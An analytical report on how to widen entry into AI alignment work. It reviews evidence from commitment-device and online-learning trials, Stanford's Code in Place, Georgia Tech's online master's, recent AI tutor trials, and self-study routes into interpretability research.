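Experimental evidence on deadlines comes from a smaller study in a different setting, in which Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch hired students to proofread several papers over three weeks. *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?* (Patterson, 2015) reports that students who could set themselves binding deadlines along the way did better than those with a single deadline at the end, and that students required to meet evenly spaced deadlines did better still. People seem to know that they procrastinate but to underestimate how much,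 so they choose deadlines that are too lenient. However, these students were paid, and an unpaid learner who misses a deadline can simply leave.

Patterson tested a commitment device in a nine-week Stanford statistics course in 2014. The participants were 657 students who had agreed to install time-tracking software, for $12 in gift cards, and Patterson randomly divided them into four groups:

- The commitment group had a daily limit on distracting websites, set at first to the goal each student had named in a survey. An email at 6:45 every morning told them their limit and let them change it. Once they exceeded it, the software blocked the sites, and they had to give a reason to unblock each one.
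- The reminder group saw a message with a link to the course after every half-hour on distracting sites.
- The focus group could block distracting sites for up to an hour when they opened the course website.
- The control group could only look at reports of how they had spent their time.

The commitment group's completion rate was 11 percentage points higher than the control group's, a relative increase of 40%. Students in the commitment group also spent 5.5 more hours on the course and scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, about the difference between students with a doctorate and those with a bachelor's degree. Completion was only about one percentage point higher with the reminders and with the focus tool, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

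These estimates are imprecise. Each group had about 165 students, and based on Patterson's standard error, the commitment device's true effect on completion could plausibly be between 1 and 20 points. It's also unclear why the device worked. Students set an average limit of 2.7 hours a day but spent only about 0.9 hours on distracting sites, almost the same as the control group. They exceeded the limit about four times in the whole course, so the blocking can't have freed up much time. The morning email may have done more by prompting students to think about how to spend the day, and Patterson acknowledges that it could have helped people who forgot about the course. The reminder group got an average of 48 messages without any clear benefit, but those messages arrived when students were already distracted.

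Only 18% of eligible students took part. Of the participants, 85% had finished college, and they were 68% more likely than others in the course to have a PhD or medical degree. Most had ambitious goals, and the commitment device was most effective for those whose background already predicted success. A similar tool in an alignment course might therefore increase the number of people who finish but make them a less varied group.

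The course also had weekly homework deadlines, with no credit for late work, and even in this keen group only 29% finished, so deadlines alone are clearly not enough. A refundable deposit, which one alignment course uses, might be a stronger commitment device. Commitment devices have helped people save money and stop smoking, but Patterson's is the only trial discussed here that tested one on people taking a free course. The first few trials of the planning exercises also looked impressive, so it would be unwise to expect another 11-point gain elsewhere.

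### Ecuador's high schools

Most of these measures act on the learner alone. *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* (Asanov, Asanov and colleagues, 2023) also tested measures aimed at teachers and at the school system. Working with Ecuador's Ministry of Education, the researchers gave more than 45,000 high-school students online lessons in entrepreneurship, statistics, scientific thinking, Spanish and English. The trials ran in three waves in different parts of the country between September 2019 and November 2020, mostly while students were studying at home because of the pandemic.

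The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each measure changed study time and scores on knowledge tests. An increase of 0.1 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance if each were the only one tested.

| Measure | Aimed at | Study time | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket for each finished lesson | Students | +0.083* | +0.007 |
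| Lottery ticket for finishing lessons and scoring well | Students | +0.107* | −0.064 |
| Study plan shared with someone at home | Students | +0.043 | +0.008 |
| Teaming up with another student | Students | +0.072 | −0.040 |
| Encouraging messages on screen | Students | +0.036 | +0.025 |
| Emails comparing a teacher's classes with others | Teachers | −0.023 | +0.025 |
| Text messages about monitoring and deadlines | Teachers | −0.076 | −0.016 |
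| Encouraging emails | Teachers | −0.038 | +0.053 |
| Central management, after 8 weeks | School system | +0.211 | +0.108* |
| Central management, after 11 weeks | School system | +0.023 | +0.126* |

The lotteries cost 17 cents per student and led students to spend 76 to 91 more minutes on the platform, but the students learned no more. The second lottery's effect on study time is also doubtful after adjusting for the number of measures tested. Shared plans had no clear effect, although the data can't rule out that they worked as well as a lottery. None of the messages to teachers clearly helped. Emails that compared classes may have encouraged teachers who were behind and led those who were ahead to relax.

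Central management was the only measure that clearly improved knowledge. In randomly chosen schools, ministry staff received weekly progress reports on each school and could press teachers whose classes fell behind. In the other schools, only the teachers saw their classes' figures. After eight weeks, students in centrally managed schools had spent about two hours longer on the platform, although this estimate is imprecise. In the ninth week, the ministry sent a stern letter to every school. Students in the self-managed schools then rushed to catch up and closed the gap in study time, but they still knew less at the end. Steady work seems to have taught students more than a late rush. Central management cost less than 60 cents per student and helped most in schools with below-average exam results, while stronger schools did just as well without it.

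Students in the comparison groups finished an average of 23.6 of 27 lessons, far more than in a typical MOOC, yet the median student answered only 22% to 44% of the knowledge questions correctly. Students can therefore finish most of a course and learn little. In the first wave, 55% of students finished every lesson. That rose to 82% in the second wave, when they had to finish to graduate, and fell to 70% in the third, when they no longer did. The requirement probably explains some of the difference, but it was not randomly assigned, and the waves also differed in region and timing.

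These students took the lessons as required schoolwork, and the ministry could remind teachers that running the course was part of their paid job. Someone working through an alignment curriculum at home has no diploma at stake and no teacher who answers to a ministry. An organiser could copy the weekly report by checking who has fallen behind and contacting them, but Asanov and colleagues point out that schemes that gave information without holding anyone accountable have been less successful.

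## Code in Place and Georgia Tech's online master's: adding teachers or a degree

Organisers of a free course don't have a government ministry's backing, but they can give learners other reasons to stay. Stanford's Code in Place, a free introduction to programming, assigns a volunteer teacher to each group of about ten learners and has them meet weekly. Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science leads to the same degree as its campus programme for about $7,000, compared with $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. Both keep far more of their students than a typical MOOC.

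### Ten learners to a volunteer

Chris Piech and Mehran Sahami, computer scientists at Stanford, started Code in Place in spring 2020, when much of California was under stay-at-home orders. It covers the first half of Stanford's introductory programming class in five or six weeks. Learners watch recorded lectures, write programs in their browser and meet online once a week in a small group with a volunteer "section leader". Stanford's on-campus section leaders are undergraduates who work about 15 hours a week, partly because they also grade assignments. In 2021 the organisers asked the Code in Place volunteers, who don't grade, for about five hours a week, according to Scientific American's *How We Got More Than 10,000 Students from 120 Countries to Embrace*.

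*Scaling Introductory Programming Courses* (Sahami, 2021) reports that within seven days more than 1,000 people applied to teach the first Code in Place course. Applicants had to give advice on debugging a Python program and record a five-minute teaching demonstration. Those accepted had two and a half hours of live training: a half-hour welcome, an hour in a group of 20 before their first class, and another hour afterwards to discuss how it had gone. *Code in Place* (2021), the organisers' paper, reports that 908 people taught 10,428 students and that 99% of the volunteers stayed to the end.

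The number of volunteers limits the number of students. The Stanford Daily's *Code in Place* (2023) reported that in April 2023, 77,000 people had registered and the organisers were short of teachers. Stanford admitted 8,762 students that year, about one for every nine who had registered. The course has since grown. Summify's *Stanford's Code in Place Info Session with Mehran Sahami*, an automatic summary of a 2026 talk, gives totals of over 60,000 students and 5,500 section leaders across five courses, with more than 1,600 leaders in the latest. Since 2024 there has also been a self-guided version, which Stanford Engineering's *Stanford's Code in Place introductory programming course offers a new model* says people can take on their own schedule. Burks (2026), in *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses*, reports that the founders introduced two more online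 courses in September 2026, meant to connect students with each other.

### Who came and how many finished

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), a study that tested a chatbot in the 2023 course, gives the most detailed figures on students. They came from 146 countries. Of the 5,831 still active after the first week, about 54% were women, compared with 17% of participants in the average Harvard or MIT computer science MOOC. These students' average age was 31, and 18% were 40 or older. Just over half reported little or no programming experience.

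This is a much better gender balance than computing courses usually have, but it's hard to say what caused it. Women may have liked learning in a small group, or Stanford may have advertised where women were likely to see it. Stanford also chose whom to admit, and the published figures don't give the gender of rejected applicants. An alignment course could copy the advertising, but it could copy the selection only if it had plenty of suitable applicants.

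Only 325 of the 8,762 admitted students (3.7%) lived in countries with low human development, hardly more than the 3.2% of registrations that Harvard and MIT got from such countries in 2017–18. These students also left sooner. After a week, 55% of them were still active, compared with 67% of the others. Among active students who weren't offered the chatbot, 28% of those from these countries took an optional exam, compared with 48% overall, although the 28% is based on only 69 people. A weekly video call may be an obstacle for someone with a poor connection.

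In 2020, 56% of Code in Place students submitted every assignment, and Sahami's later figures range from 50% to 60%. The organisers compare this with the roughly 5% who finish a typical MOOC. However, anyone can join a MOOC with a few clicks, whereas Code in Place has an application form. In 2020 about 50,000 people started the form, 20,000 completed it and 10,000 got a place. It asked about their reasons, background and available time, and the organisers recorded how long people took over it. The roughly 5,800 who finished the course were 56% of those admitted but only 12% of those who had started the form. The 12% understates how well the course retained people, since half of those who completed the form never got a place, but the 56% excludes everyone whom the form put off, who would have lowered a MOOC's completion rate.

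Harvard's and MIT's more committed online students make a better comparison. Code in Place's completion rate was at least double the rate among students who said they planned to earn a certificate, and about equal to the rate among those who had paid for one. The course is also shorter than many MOOCs, which must help.

Students also did work that the certificate didn't require. In 2023, 46% of those active after the first week took the optional four-hour exam, scoring about 87% on average. Active students attended an average of 1.65 group meetings, apparently out of the first two.

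### What the volunteers added

The organisers credit the section leaders with the high completion rate. That is plausible, because a learner who has met the teacher and nine classmates will find it harder to stop showing up. But there seems to be no published trial in which some learners got a group and others didn't. A comparison with the self-guided version wouldn't show whether the section leaders made the difference, since people with less time may well prefer that version.

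The study closest to a trial, *TeachNow* (Malik, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested extra help on top of the weekly groups. It covered a course with about 9,000 students and 600 volunteers, apparently the 2023 run of Code in Place. Whenever a volunteer had 20 minutes to spare, software offered a video call to a student who was working on an assignment at that moment. During the second and third weeks, only a randomly chosen 35% of students were eligible for these offers. The researchers compared each student who accepted with students who weren't eligible but were online at the same time, on the same assignment and equally far through the course.

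Over the following two weeks, students who had taken a call got about 40% further through the course than the comparison group, mainly because fewer of them dropped out. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect. Eligibility for an offer was random, but students accepted only about a quarter of offers. Those who agree to discuss their code with a stranger are likely to be keener than those who decline, and the comparison group included both kinds. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this but think the bias may be small because the two groups had made equal progress before the call. However, they had matched the groups on progress, so this was bound to be true. It would be safer to compare everyone who could get an offer with everyone who couldn't, whether or not they accepted, but the paper doesn't report that result.

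In the trial, when the software failed to find them a student, most volunteers went offline instead of answering questions on the course forum. They seem to have come to talk to students, so an organiser who gave them only written questions might soon lose them.

Code in Place has taught programming to large numbers of women and beginners, and women make up a far larger share of its students than is usual in computing. It is unknown how many of these students would have learned elsewhere or how many later used programming at work. After the first course, Sahami counted six students who had found full-time programming jobs and one who had become a computer science teacher. Others may have done so later or not reported it. Stanford Engineering interviewed one learner who became a software engineer at JPMorgan Chase and then came back to teach a section.

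### Georgia Tech's cut-off

Georgia Tech, whose computer science department usually ranks among the top ten in the United States, opened its online master's in spring 2014 with AT&T and the MOOC company Udacity. Students take ten courses, usually one or two at a time. They can watch lectures whenever they like, but they have the same deadlines as campus students and similar assignments and grading standards. Each teaching assistant supports about 50 students. Because the lectures don't need a room, Georgia Tech can admit most applicants. Between 2014 and 2016 it admitted 61% of online applicants, compared with 13% on campus, and about 1,660 people a year enrolled online, compared with 120 on campus.

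Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019), in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, asked whether these people would otherwise have studied elsewhere. They couldn't just compare admitted applicants with rejected ones, because the admitted ones had better academic records. The way the first applicants were admitted gave them a better comparison. Georgia Tech wanted to start with a manageable number of students, so the admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grade point average, from highest to lowest, until he had about 500 people to admit. This put the cutoff at 3.26 out of 4. Applicants couldn't have aimed for that number, because it was set only after they applied.

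Someone with an average of 3.27 is, for practical purposes, as good a student as someone with 3.25. If the share of people who enrol in a degree jumps at 3.26, the most likely reason is that people above that cut-off had a better chance of an offer. Economists measure this jump with a method called regression discontinuity. They draw one trend line through the results of applicants below the cut-off and another through those of applicants above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

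Here the cut-off affected applicants' chances of admission but did not fully determine them, because the officer later read the remaining applications and offered some of those people a place in a later term. The table shows what had happened by autumn 2016 to the 1,365 first-round applicants whose averages were within half a point of the cut-off.

| Outcome | Just below the cut-off | Estimated jump at the cut-off |
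|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 41% | +19 points |
| Enrolled in the online master's | 36% | +21 points |
| Enrolled in another degree programme | 18% | +5 points (may be chance) |
| Enrolled in any degree programme | 51% | +22 points |

Enrolment at other universities didn't fall just above the admissions cut-off, as it would have if the online master's had taken their students. Goodman and colleagues conclude that roughly everyone who got in because of the cut-off would otherwise not have enrolled in any degree. Even at the upper end of their margin of error, only about a third of these people would have studied elsewhere.

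Goodman and colleagues also checked whether people without a place had taught themselves instead. In a survey three and a half years later, which 38% of applicants answered, those just below the cut-off reported an average of 89 hours of training outside a degree, or about half an hour a week. Half of it was in MOOCs. People just above the cut-off had done no less, so the degree wasn't replacing self-study. These applicants were motivated enough to apply for a master's in computer science and had plenty of free courses to choose from, but most did very little without a programme to belong to. This suggests that publishing a curriculum may not be enough.

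### Who took the degree

Georgia Tech's online degree reached people of an age and career stage that its campus degree hardly reached. Online applicants were 34 on average and nearly 90% had a job, while the average campus applicant was 24 and had recently left college. Fewer than 0.2% of the nearly 18,000 applicants applied to both programmes. Online applicants were also less likely to have studied computer science (37%, compared with 63%), and those from American colleges came from somewhat less selective ones.

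Georgia Tech's online master's drew a less international group of applicants than its campus programme. About 70% of online applicants were American, compared with 8% on campus, where nearly 90% were Indian or Chinese. Goodman and colleagues suggest that many foreign students want to live in the United States, which an online degree doesn't let them do.

The online programme enrolled more women than the campus programme, about 216 a year compared with 36, but they made up only 13% of its students, compared with 30% on campus. Nationally, women earned 27% of computer science master's degrees in 2013. After two years, 62% of the online students were still enrolled. If that share graduates, and none would have taken a degree elsewhere, the programme adds about 130 women a year to the national total but lowers their share to just over 26%. Black and Hispanic students made up 12% of the programme's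 American students, compared with 18% of Americans earning the degree nationally.

A person who is new to a degree isn't necessarily new to the field. Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Google were among the most common employers of applicants, and AT&T employed a tenth of them. Many students were presumably programmers who wanted a better qualification. The study tracked enrolment but not jobs or pay, so it can't show how many people changed career. The figures are also about a decade old and describe a degree that was then unusually cheap for its reputation.

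The cut-off measures the effect of the whole offer, so it can't separate the effects of price, flexibility and the degree itself. Applicants rated flexibility highest. In their decision to apply, not having to commute or move was extremely important to 69%, and flexible hours to 65%. Cost and Georgia Tech's reputation were each extremely important to 53%, and professional contacts to only 19%. All of this would have mattered less if Georgia Tech had admitted 13% of applicants, as it did on campus. Code in Place was much like any MOOC in price and flexibility, so the most likely reasons for its high completion rate are the group and the application form.

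### What an alignment course could copy

Small groups with volunteer leaders cost little money. At Code in Place's rate of one leader for ten students and five hours a week for five weeks, a course for 1,000 people would need 100 leaders and 2,500 hours of their time, or well over a year of full-time work. Staff would also have to choose and train the leaders. Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding* describes a smaller version, which Foothill, a community college in California, built on Stanford's platform. The course began with five Foothill students as section leaders and had eight by 2025. According to Stanford Digital Education, Code in Place staff trained them, and the whole team met every week.

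If alignment researchers led the groups, 1,000 learners would take up little of the field's time. But a course for 10,000 would need 1,000 leaders, and by the estimate quoted earlier, only about 600 people do technical AI safety work full-time, fewer than the number of section leaders in Code in Place's latest course. Large alignment courses would therefore have to recruit most of their leaders from former students. Code in Place suggests that this could work, since 34% of the students surveyed said they would lead a section in future. With ten students to a leader, only one in ten would have to do so to staff a course of the same size.

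Former students can't teach everything, however. In a beginners' programming course, someone who learned Python last year can help because automated tests check whether a program works and catch mistakes the volunteer misses. Alignment's coding exercises are similar, and a recent student could probably lead a discussion of introductory readings. But no test can show whether a research idea is worth six months of work, and a leader who has never done research may confidently give bad advice. Volunteers can therefore expand the early stages of training much more easily than the later ones, where learners need a mentor.

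Copying Georgia Tech would be harder. Its courses each cost about $300,000 to make at first and under $200,000 later, and AT&T contributed about $4 million to start the programme. Georgia Tech earned the money back because it could teach the same material to large classes for years, but alignment material goes out of date faster. A new organisation also can't award a degree from a famous university. A more realistic option is for a university with an online master's to add one alignment course, which working programmers could take for credit. A flexible timetable costs much less to copy, and it may matter as much as the degree to a 34-year-old with a job.

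An alignment course could also copy the study's method. If it admits applicants above a cutoff score, it can ask those just above and just below the cutoff what they are doing two years later. This would take little more work than a survey, but a course with a few hundred applicants would have to combine several rounds to learn much. Assigning the last few places by lottery would be even better.

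## AI tutors: what the trials found

A large alignment course might not find enough volunteers to lead its groups. An AI tutor needs no recruiting and costs almost nothing per extra learner, but it may be able to do only part of a volunteer's job. Teachers explain ideas and give feedback on people's work. They also set a pace, notice when someone has stopped coming, and can introduce a newcomer to others in the field. Stanford's guidance for schools attributes the success of human tutoring partly to a relationship that keeps students showing up, and suggests asking which of the conditions behind that success an AI tutor lacks. An ordinary chatbot can explain things at any hour, but it replies only when the learner writes, so it probably won't contact someone who gives up in the third week.

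### Three trials from 2026

Researchers published three large randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026. In June, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial, and *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) gives the details. In August, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reported on Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the free learning site Khan Academy. In October, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reported on a study assistant that the University of Maryland built on GPT-4o.

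| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI tutor | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | 96% tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% used it at least once |
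| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |
| Who gained or lost most | Pupils already good at maths gained most | No detectable differences | Students whose parents hadn't been to university lost most |

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If a test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of pupils score between 40 and 60, and an effect of 0.26 standard deviations equals 2.6 points. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google also equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which sounds much larger mostly because pupils there tend to progress slowly. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

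In Sierra Leone, teachers decided when pupils used the AI. The researchers randomly chose half the maths classes in each school and grade, and asked their teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of the four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared device, and then the class discussed what they had learned. A field worker at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Because the other classes kept their standard lessons, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the pair work and the new lesson plan. Google's researchers say the teachers' contribution was as essential as the technology.

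Strong pupils benefited much more than weak ones. Google estimates an effect of about 0.45 for pupils who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for those who started one below it. The gains came entirely from grade 8, where the effect was about 0.35. Grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it, although only 16 classes were in that grade.

The Tennessee trial is better evidence of what happens when pupils can choose whether to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which provides hints and questions but not answers, during daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some other practice software. Pupils with Khanmigo practised for about half an hour a week. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil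 from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

The AI probably contributed little to that gain. Pupils learned about as much per hour of practice as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but after Oreopoulos and Low adjusted for this, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Far more were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

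In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure, 0.14. This is the estimated effect of a full year in the remedial programme in the trial's second year, and it is too high if pupils who had left the programme kept some of the benefit. It also combines the effects of the practice and the AI tutor, so it isn't an estimate of what the tutor added.

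### The dispute over Maryland

In the Maryland trial, Liu and colleagues randomly chose which instructors would add the assistant to their course websites. In courses where they did, final grades were lower, and students participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whom a free tutor might be expected to help most.

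Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant could have caused the drop in performance, because only 15% of students used it. About 40% of those students had a single session. Across all courses, including those matched with a similar course instead of the same one, the average loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If that loss fell only on the students who used the assistant, each of them would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to drop from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. An effect that large isn't believable for a tool most of them opened a few times.

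The assistant may have affected non-users if instructors taught differently once they had it. Each group also had only 15 instructors, so the AI group may by chance have included more who graded strictly or set few online activities. The trial therefore gives weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning and much stronger evidence that students ignore a tutor merely added to a website. It was also a weak test of tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. According to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university is still holding off on a wider launch.

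By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59, in classes whose instructors designed their own AI tools. The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't use AI. Instructors who build a tool for their own course presumably also give students a reason to use it.

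### Explaining and giving feedback

When students do use an AI tutor, the results are mostly good. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. Students' gains were equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation of the gains, so one kind of tutor could still be slightly better. The AI tutors had only simple instructions for planning lessons and teaching, which suggests that an alignment course wouldn't need elaborate software to provide decent explanations.

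Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested something closer to self-study by giving 334 university students a textbook and paying them according to their exam results. Students who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, and those who could use it freely did better than those who had to read on their own first. By contrast, Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. Unrestricted access may work well for people who want to learn, but those who want to finish their homework have a reason to copy the answer.

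An AI tutor can also choose what a learner does next. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which all the students used the same AI tutor, but half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while the other half got problems adjusted to how they were doing. The students with adjusted problems did better on the final exam. A public reading list is also a fixed series, so an AI tutor might help readers skip what they know and find the mathematics they're missing.

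### Setting a pace and noticing who has stopped

Good explanations don't help people who never ask for them. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes educational technology's "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses a tool as its makers recommend. Google's researchers had expected low use in Sierra Leone for the same reason. The 69% use they found is remarkable, but it measures how many lessons teachers gave with Gemini and how many pupils attended them, so it can't be used to predict what the same pupils would have done at home.

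Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to increase its use. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself soon after a page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often the Tennessee pupils wrote to it.

*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which primary-school children used an AI reading tutor either alone or with a human whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Nearly half of those working alone never used the tutor, even though time was set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human raised use by one to four minutes, a large relative increase, but did not improve the children's reading. According to K-12 Dive, the children who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers.

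Software can message students first, and older chatbots did so without generative AI. Meyer, Page and colleagues, in *Let's Chat*, tested one in large university courses and found that its messages raised final grades and led more students to use support such as tutoring. The chatbot in a government course reminded students of deadlines, commented on their progress and sent a weekly list of tasks with a time estimate for each, according to Campus Technology's *Virtual TA Boosts Student Success at Georgia State University* (2022).

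These messages had a larger effect than the planning exercises and pop-up reminders in free online courses, probably because the students were already enrolled, with grades and a degree at stake. Someone reading about alignment at home can ignore a chatbot's message without consequences. Modern AI tutors could write better messages than Georgia State's chatbot, for instance by asking what went wrong and suggesting a shorter exercise. The trials above didn't test whether such messages would bring back someone who has stopped studying.

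### Adults who teach themselves alignment

None of these trials took place in an alignment course or followed adults who studied a subject of their choice alone for months. The closest is an older experiment in Code in Place, whose students were mostly adults taking part by choice. In 2023, Nie and colleagues offered a random subset of these students a chat page with GPT-4. They had instructed the model not to give solutions.

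Students offered the chatbot were less likely to take the optional exam, and other forms of engagement fell too. Those who used it nevertheless seem to have scored higher in the exam than they would have without it. The fall in exam-taking is the firmer result, because it comes from comparing everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't. The estimate for users needs further assumptions, since they chose to use the chatbot and only people who took the exam have a score. It isn't clear why the offer reduced engagement, but some beginners may have decided there was little point in learning to program if an AI could do it.

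In countries with low human development, the offer had the opposite effect and raised the share of students who took the exam. This is the most hopeful result of any of the trials for widening the field. But only about 180 students from these countries were still active after the first week. The values-writing exercise also appeared to produce very large gains in groups of about that size, and most of the gain disappeared in a larger trial.

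Self-taught adults may still do better with AI tutors than schoolchildren do. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. People who look up interpretability exercises in their free time are keener than twelve-year-olds in a compulsory remedial class. The models have also improved a lot since most of these trials, so their explanations should be better now. But keenness doesn't guarantee regular study. For example, people who narrowly missed a place on Georgia Tech's online master's did little training.

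Whether AI tutors would also make the field more varied depends on who perseveres. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that the students who gained most in Fischer and colleagues' experiment knew less at the start but managed their own work well and were less prone to procrastinate. A disciplined nurse with no background in machine learning might therefore gain more from an AI tutor than a computer science graduate would. The results from Sierra Leone suggest the reverse, since the pupils who already knew more maths pulled further ahead. In either case, a nurse without a regular free evening would gain little.

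It makes sense for an organiser with few volunteers to let the AI answer questions about the material and have the volunteers contact learners who have gone quiet. Feedback is harder to assign, because a beginner can't easily tell whether an AI tutor's criticism of a research proposal is correct or only sounds plausible.

AI tutors could also leave learners with fewer contacts. Maryland students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages, though the two groups may have differed to begin with. The risk is greater for someone studying alone, who could take every question to an AI and finish an alignment curriculum without meeting anyone in the field who could write them a reference.

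## Learning alignment from open materials without a programme

Some people try to become alignment researchers using only public materials, with no facilitator, deadline or referee. If enough of them succeed, the field could widen without programmes adding places. They probably have the best chance in interpretability, where they can run quick experiments on small public models. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own" in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide he last updated in September 2025.

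### From exercises to a first result

Nanda's guide is for people who already know some Python and introductory machine learning. They spend at most a month of full-time study, about 200 hours, on linear algebra, building a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) and selected ARENA exercises. Nanda warns against reading papers for months before writing any code. Richard Ngo gives similar advice about Alignment 201, a nine-week reading list that he compiled mainly for people studying alone. He thinks early-career researchers should usually put their own machine-learning projects first.

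In one of Nanda's exercises, for example, the learner gets a chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the model's activations (the numbers it computes) at a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a "steering vector". The learner then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the small model generates text, and asks another model to rate how happy the text sounds. If the ratings rise, the vector has captured something about happiness. The results depend heavily on the size of the multiple, so the learner has to try several.

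After learning the basics, learners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. They often reproduce a published result and extend it. For example, researchers found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. A learner can test this on a newer model fairly easily by reusing the original data, or take on the harder task of looking for a similar direction for another concept.

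The learner then moves on to larger projects, in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda recommends dropping a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. The learner writes up the best projects as blog posts or papers, which Nanda considers the best credential a newcomer can have. Even posting a paper requires a contact, because new authors need an endorsement from someone who has already published on the main public archive for machine-learning papers. Nanda suggests looking for a mentor by emailing a paper's first author, not its most famous one, with a question or a small result that builds on the paper. He tells people who ask him for mentorship to apply to his group at MATS.

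The basics and the throwaway projects take 300 to 400 hours at Nanda's full-time pace. Someone with ten free hours a week would need seven to nine months before starting a serious project. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises people to allow about a year for learning and finding a job, and to make sure they can afford it.

Newcomers also need a good problem to work on. In December 2022 Nanda published 200 open problems in interpretability, and a volunteer made the *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort them by difficulty and find collaborators. By July 2023 only 12 of the problems had any work listed, according to the prediction-market page *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). People may have worked on others without reporting it, but publishing the list did not quickly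 lead to many recorded solutions.

Such lists also go out of date. *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the makers of the free software library TransformerLens, told newcomers that the bar for entry was low because so few people worked in the field. Nanda's 2025 guide describes several once-popular topics as fads. He no longer recommends studying toy models trained on simple algorithms, once his own subject, and says that some other topics now have a much higher bar for a new contribution. He now suggests, among other projects, trying to discover the secret word that a public model has been trained to hide. Someone working alone, without friends in the field to tell them that a topic is exhausted, may find out only after finishing the project.

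### People who tried

Many accounts of self-study cover only the early steps. *ARENA learning experience* records 42.7 hours spent on the exercises, using free online computing because the writer's own computer wasn't powerful enough.

| Part of ARENA | Hours | What the learner skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 8.7 | An exercise on ray tracing and three parts of the one on backpropagation |
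| Transformers and interpretability | 8.0 | Part of the work on sampling and some of the interpretability exercises |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0 | Nothing mentioned |
| Training at scale | 10.0 | Most exercises outside one section |

This is about a fifth of the time Nanda allows for the basics, and the learner spent only five hours on interpretability itself. They found some of that material hard and didn't want to spend longer on it. These gaps would have counted as incomplete work in a course, but they may have been sensible choices. Nanda also tells people to skip most of ARENA and concentrate on what they need.

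Another learner, in *ARENA*, describes joining a study group at "RC", probably the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. The learner lists the topics the group covered (fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models) and says notes may follow. The two accounts show that people use the exercises without being admitted to the ARENA programme, but neither learner reports doing research afterwards.

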